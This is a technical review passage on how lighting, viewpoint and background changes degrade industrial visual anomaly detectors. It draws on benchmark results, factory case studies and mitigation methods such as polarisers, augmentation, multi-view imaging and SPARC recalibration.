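The most harmful type of change depends on the product. Different lighting lowered PatchCore's accuracy by 4 points on the packets and 22 on the circuit boards. Moving or rotating the metal parts did no harm, but either change lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points on the boards. The worst change for the packets was a new background with boxes of a different colour, which reduced the detector to chance even though the packets were the same. An unfamiliar surface beside the product can raise PatchCore's anomaly score as much as a fault in the product.

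These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of a shift than comparisons between datasets do, but some are not fully matched. The two background tests used different metal plates from the other tests. PatchCore's score on metal parts rose from 87.9% to 96.6% under different lighting, but the new light may have shown the defects more clearly, or that group of parts may have been easier.

A high score under the original lighting did not mean a detector would do well when the lighting changed. On the circuit boards, PaDiM, which models the normal appearance of each image position separately, and GNL, which adjusts itself to the test images, both started with an almost perfect AUROC, above PatchCore's 96.3%. Under different lighting, PatchCore fell the least, to 73.9%, while GNL fell to 20.2% and PaDiM to 10.4%.

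GNL's result also depended heavily on image size. On the boards under different lighting, its AUROC was 20.2% with images of 256 by 256 pixels and 71.5% with images of 512 by 512 pixels. In the original light, it scored 100.0% with the smaller images and 99.9% with the larger, so an engineer who tested only in that light would have had no reason to prefer the larger ones.

An AUROC of 10.4% is far below the roughly 50% expected from a detector that doesn't respond to defects. PaDiM gave the good board a higher anomaly score than the defective one in about nine pairs out of ten. One possible cause is that the good and defective boards differed in something besides their defects, such as daylight. The researchers photographed the boards in the morning, afternoon and evening, and if the mix of daylight differed between the two groups, PaDiM may have responded to that difference. Part of the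 drop would then come from how the test was composed.

PaDiM's AUROC also fell from 85.7% to 63.3% when the position of the metal parts changed, and to 41.0% when their scale changed. PatchCore's AUROC held steady after the change of position and fell 7 points after the change of scale. This fits the earlier finding that detectors are sensitive to shifts when they compare each patch only with the same position in other images.

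Real changes also reduced PatchCore's accuracy much more than simulated ones. When software altered the brightness, contrast, focus or noise of MVTec AD images, the area under PatchCore's precision-recall curve fell by an average of 0.9 points. Under RobustAD's real changes, it fell by 27 points on circuit boards and 35 on packets. The two datasets contain different products, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from simulating the changes.

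### Twelve views and ten lights

A lamp that works well for one camera angle may produce glare at another, so testing light and viewpoint separately can miss errors that occur only in combination. Cao and colleagues designed their M²AD dataset to cover these combinations. They placed each of 999 specimens on a turntable and photographed it from 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, under ten lighting arrangements made from four bar lights and a ring light. That gives 120 images per specimen and 119,880 in total. The specimens are everyday objects such as dice, teapots and toy cars, and the team made the holes, scratches, dents and bends deliberately.

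The reconstruction-based detector Dinomaly has an image AUROC of 99.6% on MVTec AD and 81.3% on M²AD. Cao and colleagues included all 120 combinations of M²AD's 12 views and 10 lighting conditions in the training images, so Dinomaly had seen every condition in which it was tested. Its lower score on M²AD suggests that subtle defects are harder to detect when normal appearance varies widely. The 18-point gap compares two datasets, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy Dinomaly would lose under a new view or lighting condition.

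Small defects also explain some of the gap. The smallest cover about four pixels when the image is reduced to 256 by 256. When the researchers doubled Dinomaly's input from 224 to 448 pixels a side and combined the ten lights for each view, its AUROC rose from 83.0% to 88.3%. Both tests used the same lights and views, so the gain came from finer detail. Results also varied by product, from 71.7% for dolls to 91.6% for teapots with the smaller images.

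The 81.3% would probably be lower if it covered every image of a defect. Before calculating it, the team removed images in which the defect was not reliably detectable. To identify these, they split the data into three parts, trained a separate supervised network on each, and compared the networks' predictions with defects that people had marked. They kept an image only if a network found the defect with at least 50% confidence and the predicted outline overlapped the marked one by at least 30%, measured as the area the two outlines shared divided by the total area they covered together.

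About 75% of the defective images passed. The remaining quarter may include images with defects that a person could see but the networks missed. A station with one camera and one lamp might have to judge an image like these, and any defect it missed would still count, even if a benchmark had excluded the image.

Cao and colleagues also combined the images of each specimen. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors run on small input images. The first column is for single images, excluding those in which the defect is undetectable. The second is for each view, with the images taken under the ten lights combined. The third is for each specimen, with the scores of all 120 images averaged.

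| Detector | Single image | One view, ten lights | Whole specimen, 120 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO | 72.2% | 74.4% | 84.3% |
| RD++ | 78.8% | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| MSFlow | 60.5% | 64.2% | 78.3% |
| Dinomaly | 81.3% | 83.0% | 90.0% |
| INP-Former | 67.3% | 70.5% | 81.0% |

Combining the lights raised the AUROC by 1 to 4 points, and adding the other views raised it by a further 7 to 14. Views probably helped more because a defect on the far side of a specimen is hidden from the camera under any lighting. The gain from combining lights may be larger than it looks, since the single-image column leaves out the hardest images, which raises its scores.

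Averaging uses the extra images inefficiently when a defect appears in only a few of them. Suppose the scores of good images have a standard deviation of 1, and a defect raises the score by 3 wherever it is visible. If it is visible in 10 of 120 images, it raises the specimen's average by 0.25. If the scores vary independently, the standard deviation of that average is 1/√120, or about 0.09, so the defective specimen stands out by 2.7 standard deviations. In a single image whose angle and lighting reveal the defect, it would stand out by 3.

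In practice, photographs of one specimen share its colour, finish and any harmless marks, so the variation is not independent and extra images cancel less of the noise than the example assumes. Cao and colleagues found that the benefit of adding images soon levelled off and sometimes reversed. When they averaged 72 images instead of 48, the AUROC of RD++ for whole specimens fell by 0.9 points.

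## What failures have been documented in factories?

Accounts from factories confirm that glare, stray light and harmless differences between parts cause inspection errors, but they rarely include error counts. Researchers in a laboratory can photograph one part before and after moving a lamp, but engineers on a production line usually notice the errors first, then look through the images to judge the cause.

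The two most direct cases come from a cooker-hood line in Türkiye and a system that inspects boxed glass bottles. Engineers blamed the on-site lighting in both cases. Trials with steel sleeves and lamp parts add detail about reflections, part position and surface variation, but the systems in those trials were not inspecting live production.

### Glare on cooker hoods

In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe an inspection cell that their employer, TEKNOPAR, integrated at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory. A robot arm moves a camera and a ring of LEDs over the glass and metal surfaces of each cooker hood. A YOLOv8 object-detection network draws boxes around possible defects, and an operator checks each box.

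While installing the cell, the team found that the factory's bright overhead lamps caused reflections and shadows that made the network less accurate. The same lighting was too weak for reliable photographs. Both problems can occur together on a shiny surface because the lamp's reflection may saturate one spot while the rest of the panel stays dark.

The team added lamps, repositioned them to spread the light more evenly, and trained the network on images taken under the new lighting. A polarising filter on the camera suppressed the remaining reflections on the glass. The team adjusted the lighting several times because workers in the cell needed enough light for safety, while the camera needed soft light with few highlights.

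After these repairs, the defect detector was about 85% accurate, measured against reference inspections. Ünal and colleagues don't report its accuracy before the repairs, so their account is evidence that glare caused errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many. They also don't separate the effects of the lamps, the filter and the retraining.

Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the backlit icons on the control buttons looked like surface defects against the white background. Better lighting alone might not fix these errors, because they came from how one product variant looks.

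The paper gives no separate rate for missed defects. Operators looked at the hoods 82% less often when the cell was running, so they had fewer chances to notice a scratch the network missed.

### Stray light on glass bottles

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) reports a system's accuracy before and after it moved to the production site. The researchers come from Polytechnique Montréal and Sycodal, a company that works on such systems. A camera photographs a box of six bottles from above. The software then divides the picture into six and classifies each bottle as good or defective. A bottle is defective if its rim is broken, its base is cracked or it is the wrong way up.

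On validation images from the development phase, the network's F1 was 93.3%, scored per image rather than per pixel. On 455 images from a bad period during on-site testing, F1 fell to 76.6%. Two experts reviewed a sample of the images and found that ambient light had altered them because the camera's exposure setting was unsuitable. They also found that the line had started to produce bottles with an open mark in the body, a defect that the training images did not include. The network's predictions for those bottles were almost random.

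Both causes contributed to the drop of 16.7 percentage points, and Abbassi and colleagues do not separate their effects. The drop also overstates the system's usual error rate, because the team deliberately collected images from a period when the network was performing badly.

Discarding low-confidence answers removed few of the network's errors. The researchers discarded any answer with a confidence below 58%. Their figures imply that the network was wrong about 32.7% of the on-site images, but the discarded errors made up only 2.2% of the images, so about 93% of the wrong answers passed.

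A second check compared each image's pixel values and general appearance with those of the training images. It rejected 59% of the on-site images as too different. The network misclassified 42% of the rejected images and 19% of the accepted ones. The rejected group probably included many bottles with the new defect, so the difference in error rates does not measure the effect of lighting alone.

The researchers then retrained the network on the recent images, using its own predictions as labels. They did the same for a system that inspects printed wooden ice-lolly sticks. The table shows the F1 scores with and without the two checks.

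| Network | Bottles, validation | Bottles, on site | Sticks, validation | Sticks, on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% | 76.6% | 93.2% | 45.7% |
| Retrained on all recent images | 80.2% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 48.8% |
| Retrained on images that passed both checks | 93.8% | 79.1% | 88.0% | 59.7% |

Retraining on every recent image made the bottle network worse, because it was trained on its own errors. Filtering the images before retraining raised its on-site F1 by 2.5 points. Even this small gain may be overstated, since the on-site score covers all the recent images, including those used for retraining. The resulting score was still well below the 90% that the engineers required on validation images before installing a system for testing. The paper does not test a corrected exposure setting, so it is unclear how much accuracy that simpler fix would have restored.

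Accuracy fell far more for the sticks than for the bottles. The experts traced this drop to slight damage to the printer's ink dispenser, not to lighting or viewpoint. The damage had smudged the prints, a fault absent from the network's training data. A sudden fall in accuracy on a production line is therefore weak evidence of a lighting problem until someone has looked at the parts.

### Reflections and hidden edges on steel sleeves

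In the master's thesis *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line* (University of Vaasa), Ashraf (2026) studied partly polished steel sleeves about 5 cm long. The thesis describes a test bench with an inexpensive webcam above a ring light and matte white walls around the sleeve, although it calls this a "real production setting". Its results concern real industrial parts, not errors on a running line.

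Ashraf trained SimpleNet, an anomaly detector, on 340 images of good sleeves and tested it on 10 good and 53 defective ones. Its image AUROC was 53%, barely better than chance. The same program reached at least 99.9% on three products from MVTec AD, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Varying the training images slightly, stabilising the training and smoothing the anomaly map less raised the AUROC on the sleeves to 80%. (The text of the thesis puts this gain at about 14 points, but its own table shows 27.)

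With only ten good test images, a single unusual reflection could move the AUROC by up to 10 points.

Ashraf examined the images that the detector had misjudged. False alarms on good sleeves clustered around the ring light's reflection, shadows at the bevelled edges, and specks of dust. The reflection moved whenever a sleeve lay slightly differently, and the detector treated an unusual position as abnormal. The table gives the thesis's estimates of how many defective sleeves the detector caught.

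| Defect | Test images | Estimated share detected | Main reason for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 10 | 88% | Very thin or shallow, or aligned with the surface texture |
| Deformed bevel | 11 | 82% | Oblique view |
| Dent | 11 | 68% | Gradual shading, lost among reflections |
| Narrow flaw near a bevel | 9 | 52% | Strong shadows and reflections around it |
| Discolouration | 12 | 38% | Similar to the metal's normal colour |

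The deformed bevels provide the clearest evidence about viewpoint. They are obvious from the front but almost invisible from an oblique angle, and Ashraf attributes nearly all of the misses to the sleeve's orientation. Basic optics makes this explanation plausible, but a detection rate of 82% on 11 images means there were only about two misses, too few to establish how often orientation is the cause.

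Other features of the dataset could also have lowered the scores. The average defect covered just 0.08% of the image. Some of the supposedly good training sleeves had faint scratches or dark specks, which taught the detector to accept similar marks. The thesis does not compare scores for the same sleeve in several positions, which would have separated the effect of position from the effects of these other features. Ashraf recommends a rigid holder and diffuse lighting but did not test either.

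### Good parts that differ from one another

In an undated customer story, Intel describes a trial at the lighting manufacturer Signify, for which it supplied the software and processors. The trial took place before any deployment. Signify wanted to inspect the burners of greenhouse lamps, the ceramic tubes that emit the light, for cracks and residues, some less than a millimetre across.

Signify filmed 40 good burners and 11 defective ones, one for each type of defect, as they rotated. It filmed each burner once with back lighting and once with side lighting. Each video had 512 frames, for a total of 52,224 images.

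Although there were many images, each type of defect appeared on only one tube. If that tube also had a harmless mark near the defect, the two appeared mostly in the same frames, and the network could not learn to distinguish them. Intel reports that the network sometimes responded to areas outside the defect for this reason. It also reports that good burners varied a lot compared with the changes caused by defects.

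The model's errors were thus due to the appearance of the parts and a narrow training set, not to a change in lighting. The story gives no rate of missed defects or false rejects. Its proposed remedy was to photograph each defect on several burners, which Signify had not yet done. Lighting mattered earlier, because it determined what the camera could record. Back lighting worked for most types of defect, but some showed up best under side lighting.

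Wear can cause a similar confusion. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) covers used parts that a factory may restore and resell. In one example, a network responded to surface irregularities on a casting that was slightly worn but still acceptable. The researchers chose the image to illustrate a type of failure, so it does not indicate how common the error is.

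A network that relies on the wrong region of an image can also let a defective part pass inspection. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin, 2021) studied exhaust welds at the car-parts maker Faurecia. The factory's leak test does not cover four welds on each exhaust, so they depend on visual inspection. The customer required 97% accuracy, and the network reached 97.5%, 57.5%, 80.5% and 96.5% on the four welds. In one example, it passed a defective weld after responding to the wrong region.

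El Houd and colleagues mainly blame the scarcity of defective examples and do not mention a change in light or viewpoint. To fix the problem, they used a heat map, which colours the image areas that most influenced the network's answer. They measured the share of the map that was red and gave it, with the network's scores, to a second classifier. The best version was at least 98.1% accurate on every weld. However, the red share measures the size of the influential area, not its position, so the improvement does not prove that the network had started to rely on the weld.

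### Error counts without causes

Circuit-board factories keep extensive records of false rejects, but these are little help in identifying lighting errors unless someone also notes the cause. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes the usual process, in which a machine measures each solder joint and compares the result with limits set by an engineer. An operator then checks the boards outside the limits and clears many of them. These false rejects can result from overly strict limits as well as from reflections.

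Accounts of successful systems also leave the causes of errors unexplained. *DVQI* (2023) covers a circuit-board inspection system made by DarwinAI, which inspected about 55.5 million components in its first year at one manufacturer. In one month it caught 473 defective boards among 9,218, but we can't tell from that count how many defective boards it missed or what they had in common. *Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect* reports that its system cut a factory's false-error rate from 16.83% to 2.80%, but a rate alone cannot show whether the errors came from lighting, part variation or a badly chosen threshold.

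Vendors more readily cite reflections as a cause, but they often don't identify a factory. Petry (2021), in *Deep learning tools improve inspection of terminal spot welding*, writes that shadows and reflections on good welds are often as large as real defects. Petry was a director at Cognex, which sells inspection systems. The claim is consistent with how shiny metal reflects light, but it is anecdotal because the article identifies no plant and gives no measurements.

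### Why the public record is thin

Some of the evidence is unpublished because of commercial secrecy. Abbassi and colleagues could not release their bottle and stick images because of non-disclosure agreements with the manufacturers, so other researchers cannot check how much of the accuracy loss came from lighting. Ünal and colleagues write that details such as on-site lighting adjustments are "usually confined to internal reports". Their own paper includes such details but omits the accuracy before the repair.

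Engineers also correct many faults before a factory depends on the system. The hood team found its glare problem during installation, and the bottle network failed during on-site testing. Petry recommends a "burn-in" period in which the new system runs alongside full manual inspection. An expert reviews every image on which the two disagree, and the ones the system misjudged can go into its training set. A reflection that causes a hundred false rejects during this period can supply a hundred new training images, and nobody has reason to call it an incident.

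A missed defect that harms a customer is more likely to become public, through a recall. Two general web searches for a recall traced to a factory's vision system found none. They were not a systematic search of recall databases, and they did not cover food and drug recalls or the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Keyword searches can also return unrelated recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744* (2025), filed by Toyota with the US road-safety regulator, mentions cameras and software, but the fault is in the car's own rear-view system.

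Recall files could contain the missing information. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) studied 2,120 car recalls using the chronologies that manufacturers submit, which describe each step of the investigation and who took part. Many of the recalls involved quality problems at suppliers. An investigator might trace such a problem to a supplier's inspection camera, but readers would learn this only if the manufacturer included it in the chronology.

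Recalls also cover only products that have left the factory, so recall files would not include false rejects or escapes caught at a later assembly station. Some industries may have other rules that require manufacturers to report inspection errors.

Because of these gaps, published cases can't be used to estimate how often light or viewpoint causes failures. Suppose two stations with lighting faults appear in print. They would represent about 100 affected stations if one such fault in 50 is published, but about 10,000 if one in 5,000 is. Nobody has published the total number of stations either, so even a complete list of failures would not give a rate.

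Error rates from a single station can also mislead when the data come from its worst period. If a station misjudges 5% of parts for 51 weeks of the year and 33% for one week, its yearly average is about 5.5%. A paper based on the bad week would report a rate about six times as high. But the factory still has to deal with every part from that week, and the yearly average would barely show that anything had gone wrong.

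## What makes inspection less sensitive to light and viewpoint?

A factory can use hardware to keep the image from changing, train a model to tolerate the change, or recalibrate the model after the change. Hardware comes first because it can also prevent changes that hide a defect, which software cannot undo. Engineers can predict what most hardware does to an image from basic optics, while the evidence on software comes mainly from benchmarks.

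### Keeping the image the same

An opaque enclosure keeps daylight and room light off the part, but it doesn't stop the station's own lamp from ageing or the part's finish from changing.

A strobed lamp reduces the effect of any outside light that still gets in, because the lamp flashes briefly and brightly and the camera collects light only during the flash. Suppose daylight adds 60 to every pixel value during a 10 ms exposure. If the exposure drops to 0.5 ms and the flash is 20 times as bright as the old lamp, the lamp contributes as much as before, but daylight adds only 3. A lens filter matched to the lamp's colour reduces this further. If it passes a band 40 nm wide out of roughly 300 nm of visible light, daylight adds about 0.4. With the filter, however, the camera records only one colour, so the station can no longer distinguish cream caps from white ones by hue.

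Polarising filters reduce glare. A polariser passes only light waves that vibrate in one orientation. Engineers put one on the lamp and another, turned by 90 degrees, on the lens. Mirror-like reflections mostly keep the orientation set by the first filter, so the second blocks them. Light from a matte surface loses that orientation, and about half of it passes through the second filter. With ideal filters, the camera receives a quarter of the light it would otherwise get from a matte surface, so the lamp has to be four times as bright. On bare metal, nearly all reflected light is mirror-like, and the filters may remove the reflection that makes a scratch visible.

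A telecentric lens largely removes size errors and keeps a raised stud aligned with its base when the camera moves sideways, but it does not correct for tilt. The front of the lens must be at least as wide as the area it photographs, so it is impractical for a part as large as a car door.

A rigid fixture limits how much a part can tilt. If it holds the part to within 0.1 degrees instead of 2, a reflected ray shifts by less than 2 mm at a distance of 500 mm, instead of about 35 mm. Parts that differ in shape will still reflect light differently in the same fixture.

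A reference target, such as a grey patch with printed dots beside the part, reveals a change in light or viewpoint but doesn't prevent it. If the patch darkens, a program can lengthen the exposure, and if the dots move, it can realign the image. But the patch measures only the total light. Suppose a good surface has a pixel value of 120 and a scratch has a value of 96. If the lamp loses 30% of its output and daylight adds 36 to both values, the surface stays at 120 and the patch looks normal, but the scratch rises to 103 and is harder to see. A program could subtract the daylight by using a second photograph taken with the lamp off.

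### Training on more varied images

The most realistic way to train a model for other conditions is to photograph good parts in those conditions, because the images then contain real highlights in the right places. However, five lamp settings, five tilts and three finishes already make 75 combinations to photograph. More examples also reduce errors without eliminating them. When Madan and colleagues retrained a network on its known errors, a search still found new ones.

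Software can imitate some changes more cheaply by altering existing photographs, which is called augmentation. A program multiplies pixel values to imitate a brighter or dimmer lamp. For a new camera position, it moves each pixel (x, y) to

x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

where the eight numbers h₁ to h₈ depend on how the camera moves. For a flat matte surface and an ideal lens, this gives exactly the right geometry. It misplaces the top of a raised stud, though, and it moves a highlight as if somebody had painted it on the metal.

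Too much augmentation can make a model miss defects. Suppose a stain reflects 15% less light than the clean surface around it, and the training set includes copies of clean images with brightness scaled by 0.8 to 1.2. An anomaly detector's memory then contains clean patches that are 15% darker than usual. A patch from the middle of the stain closely matches one of them and gets a low anomaly score, so only the stain's edge may stand out. Similarly, training on rotated images can hide a crooked label, and training on blurred images can hide a fine scratch. The simulated changes should therefore be no larger than those expected at the inspection station.

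Published results include a gain and a failure. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues, 2026) modifies a detector called MMR in three ways. In MMR, a "student" network learns to reproduce the features that a pretrained "teacher" network computes from good parts, and a poor reproduction signals a defect.

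The first modification added synthetic images of good parts. For the aero-engine blades of AeBAD-S, an image generator trained on the real photographs produced three synthetic images for every real one. The second let the teacher adapt to the factory's images, with a fixed copy of the original teacher to restrain it. Training minimised

L = L(student, adapting teacher) + λ L(adapting teacher, fixed teacher)

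where each L on the right measures how much two networks' features differ. Without the second term, student and teacher could agree on the same features for every image, and defects would no longer produce a difference. The third modification outlined the part automatically and ignored anomaly scores outside the outline.

The table gives the image AUROC on the blades before and after the modifications.

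| Test condition | MMR | Modified | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 85.6% | 88.5% | 2.9 |
| New background | 84.4% | 90.6% | 6.2 |
| New lighting | 88.8% | 91.5% | 2.7 |
| New viewpoint | 79.9% | 82.1% | 2.2 |
| Mean | 84.7% | 88.2% | 3.5 |

The gain was about as large under new lighting or a new viewpoint as under the training conditions, so the detector improved in general without becoming much more tolerant of those two changes. The gain was larger on new backgrounds, as expected when the detector ignores everything outside the part. A new viewpoint remained the hardest condition. PatchCore, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues list for comparison, scored 75.2% under the training conditions, 74.6% under new lighting and 60.1% from a new viewpoint.

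Adding synthetic images made the results worse on MVTec AD. Many of the images labelled as good looked defective, so the detector learned to treat defect-like marks as normal. The researchers did not ignore the background for transistors, where the fault can be in how the components are arranged. An outline that follows a component can't show that the component is in the wrong place.

Renderings from CAD models allow training before a part exists. A common approach is to vary light, pose and background far more than a factory would, in the hope that the trained model will treat real photographs as one more variation. In tests for their review, Tao and Choi found that adding more renderings did not by itself close the gap between rendered and real images. What was varied, the capacity of the detector and the use of a small set of real photographs could matter more.

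A CAD model can also help after training. A program can render the part in its estimated position, then compare the rendered outline and depth with the camera's measurements. If the system has mistaken one bracket for another, a missing hole may reveal the error. The check is little use for finding scratches and stains, which don't change the part's overall geometry.

### Combining several views and lights

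Several photographs can show defects that one would miss, and they can help to separate a defect from a harmless mark. For a matte surface without shadows, the brightness under lamp k is

Iₖ = ρ N·Lₖ

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, N is the direction it faces, and Lₖ gives the direction and strength of the lamp. Three lamps in suitably different directions provide three equations, which are enough to calculate ρ and N at every pixel. A stain mainly changes ρ, while a dent changes N. Shiny metal breaks the assumption of a matte surface, so its highlights can produce false dents.

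A simpler method keeps each pixel's darkest value across all the lamps. This removes highlights that appear under some lamps but not others. It also removes a scratch that shines under only one lamp, so it is a poor choice for dark-field lighting.

Other systems score each photograph separately and combine the scores. Averaging can lower the score of a defect that only a few photographs show. The vial line rejects on any single high score, so each added photograph increases the total number of false rejects. With 12 independent photographs per part, each may falsely reject only about 0.08% of good parts to keep the total at 1%. By the calculation Deng used, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,600 good parts per view, compared with 299 for a 1% rate.

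Every extra photograph also takes time. If a turntable needs 0.3 seconds to reach each of 12 positions and settle, and the station takes ten photographs at each position under different lamps, at 20 ms each, the sequence takes 12 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 6 seconds. A line that makes a part every two seconds would need three such stations. Twelve fixed cameras would save the turning time but cost more and need more space. If the part moves on a conveyor at 500 mm per second, it travels 10 mm between photographs, so a program has to realign the photographs before combining their pixels.

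A station could save time by photographing every part once and running the full sequence only on parts with doubtful scores. If 5% of parts need it, the average extra time is 0.3 seconds per part. However, a part whose defect is hidden in the first photograph may get an ordinary score and skip the full sequence.

### Stronger features and a safer threshold

SuperAD and SuperADD, two entries in the public competitions on MVTec AD 2, rely on large pretrained networks to make features less sensitive to lighting. Neither trains a network on the factory's images.

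*SuperAD* works much like PatchCore, using features from DINOv2. It summarises each defect-free training image as one list of numbers, picks 16 images that differ as much as possible, and stores their patch features from four layers of the network. Early layers respond more to texture and edges, and later ones more to what an object is. For a new image, the detector measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored feature at each layer, then averages the four resulting maps.

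These features held up fairly well when the light changed from regular to mixed, with AU-PRO₀.₀₅ falling only from 60.5% to 58.4%. However, the developers chose the threshold using labelled test images, and a new production line has few labelled defects for this. They also report false alarms on highlights in vials and cans, and missed objects in fruit jelly where reflections made dark contamination look paler.

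For SuperADD, Roming and colleagues changed several steps:

1. They replaced DINOv2 with its successor DINOv3, in a version with about 840 million parameters.
2. They cut each image into overlapping squares of 640 by 640 pixels, so that the features depend less on where an object lies in the whole image.
3. They multiplied the pixel values of the training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate different exposures.
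4. They drew the memory from all the training images used to build it, not just 16, and preferred features with few close neighbours. Rare but normal appearances are thus more likely to stay in the memory.
5. They set the threshold from good images alone. They held back an eighth of the training images, found the score that 95% of the values in their anomaly maps stayed below, and multiplied it by a fixed factor. Factors of 1.3 to 1.5 worked well.

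The last step raises the threshold so that good surfaces can score higher when the light changes without being marked as defects. If 95% of the values are below 10, a factor of 1.4 puts the threshold at 14. A faint defect with a score of 12 would then go unmarked. In one example, the anomaly map showed a scratch on sheet metal, but only part of it remained after the threshold was applied.

The third step imitates a lamp change imperfectly. According to the published description, the program scales the pixels after normalisation, which subtracts an average value and divides by a measure of spread. In the green channel, that average is about 116 out of 255. A factor of 0.8 therefore changes green values of 200 and 60 to 183 and 71, whereas a lamp that lost 20% of its light would change them to 160 and 48. The scaling mainly changes contrast and doesn't move highlights.

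In mixed light, SuperAD's F1 on fabric fell by 12.1 points, far more than SuperADD's, but on cans both models' scores collapsed. Roming and colleagues did not test the brightness scaling separately, so the improvement on fabric may come from the new network or another change instead.

### Recalibrating on a new lot

SPARC, a method by Han and colleagues, adjusts an existing detector to new conditions using two to eight images of verified good parts from the new lot. It needs no defective examples or retraining. It assumes that light, placement or the camera makes the features at each image position vary from part to part in only a few directions, and it removes that variation.

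The correction works as follows:

1. The pretrained network computes a feature at every position p of each of the k calibration images.
2. For each position, SPARC calculates the average feature μₚ and subtracts it from the k features.
3. It finds the perpendicular directions that span the remaining differences. There are at most k − 1 of them, because the differences add up to zero. These directions, each with length 1, form the columns of a matrix Vₚ.
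4. It corrects the feature fₚ of every new image with the formula

   f′ₚ = fₚ − VₚVₚᵀ(fₚ − μₚ)

5. If the detector compares parts with stored training features, SPARC applies the same formula to those and rebuilds the detector's memory or model. The detector then scores the corrected features as usual.

The term VₚVₚᵀ(fₚ − μₚ) is the part of the difference from the average that lies along the removed directions. The components perpendicular to those directions don't change.

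In a made-up example with two numbers per feature, the stored feature for bare metal is (3, 7). Two good parts from the new lot have glare at this position and give (3, 9) and (3, 11). Their average is (3, 10), and they vary only in the second number. A third good part with stronger glare gives (3, 14), and a scratched part gives (6, 12). Before correction, the third good part is 7 away from the stored feature and the scratched part is only 5.8 away. SPARC sets the second number to 10 in every feature, including the stored one. The third good part's distance then falls to 0 and the scratched part's to 3.

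SPARC removes only variation within the new lot. If every new part had given exactly (3, 10), SPARC would have found no variation to remove, and each part would still be 3 away from the stored feature. A slipped camera bracket can cause such a constant offset. SPARC leaves the average in place because some detectors need it. Removing the average as well lowered one detector's AUROC by 34.5 points compared with SPARC alone.

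Han and colleagues tested seven detectors whose image scores depend on patch features. Three were PatchCore, PaDiM and SPADE. The others were AnomalyDINO, which stores DINOv2 features; SubspaceAD, which models how normal features vary; WinCLIP, which uses CLIP; and MuSc, which compares the test images with one another. They drew eight good images at random from each test set, evaluated the detectors on the rest, and repeated this five times.

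On the two benchmarks with deliberate shifts, MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S, image AUROC rose by 13.8 points on average and AU-PRO₀.₃ by 3.5. On VisA and RAD, which have no deliberate shift, the changes were smaller and mixed. The table gives the change in image AUROC in percentage points, and its second results column comes from a stricter test on MVTec AD 2.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | MVTec AD 2, unseen scenes only | AeBAD-S | VisA | RAD |
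|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +4.0 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +5.4 | +14.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| MuSc | +33.1 | +0.3 | +8.2 | −1.4 | −3.2 |

MVTec AD 2 contains several photographs of each scene under different lights, so in the main test a detector could be calibrated on one photograph of an arrangement of walnuts and evaluated on another photograph of the same arrangement. When Han and colleagues used a stricter test, evaluating the detectors only on scenes not used for calibration, the average gain across the seven detectors fell from 18.3 points to 1.6.

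The formula suggests why. Each calibration feature differs from the average only along the removed directions, so correction gives all eight calibration images exactly the same features. A photograph that closely resembles one of them also ends up near the average and looks very normal. Every part on a production line is new, so the smaller gain is the better guide, though SubspaceAD's 5.4-point gain would still be useful.

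Han and colleagues also calibrated six of the detectors on old training images instead of images from the new lot. On average, image AUROC fell by 0.3 points with the old images and rose by 14.3 points with the new ones. They conclude that the calibration images must come from the new conditions. That is plausible, but the old images also showed different scenes, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of new lighting from that of repeated scenes.

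SPARC did better than simpler corrections that used the same eight images. Averaged over all four benchmarks and eight detector versions, it raised image AUROC by 4.6 points. Using one set of directions for the whole image raised it by 0.8 points, and subtracting only the average at each position lowered it by 6.6. However, because SPARC treats each position separately, the same part of the product has to appear at the same place in every image, so the method still depends on a good fixture.

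If one of SPARC's eight calibration parts has a scratch, the scratch adds its own direction at that position, and the correction can then weaken similar scratches there. In the main test on MVTec AD 2, PatchCore's gain of 14.8 points fell to 11.7 with one defective part among the eight, 8.0 with two and 2.6 with three, and became a loss of 1.7 points with four. AU-PRO₀.₃, which measures how well defects are marked, was already below its uncorrected value with two defective parts.

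If 0.5% of parts are defective, eight unchecked parts have about a 4% chance of including a defective one. A worn tool that damages every part would be worse. If the depth of the damage varies from part to part, SPARC may treat it as harmless variation and remove it.

Even with perfect calibration parts, removing directions can hide a defect, because defects and harmless variation can change a feature in the same direction. In the two-number example, a stain that gives (3, 2) would become (3, 10) and score 0. Han and colleagues measured the share of the defective patches' squared distance from the average that lay along the removed directions. It was 11.9% on MVTec AD 2, 6.4% on AeBAD-S, 19.5% on VisA and 7.2% on RAD. If defects pointed in random directions, the share would be at most 7/1,536, or about 0.5%.

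The correction still helped on the two benchmarks with shifts because it removed more from good patches than from defective ones. The gap between their average distances from the calibration mean grew by 52% on MVTec AD 2 and 13% on AeBAD-S. On VisA, the correction removed almost a fifth of the defect signal, but the gap grew by only 0.3%.

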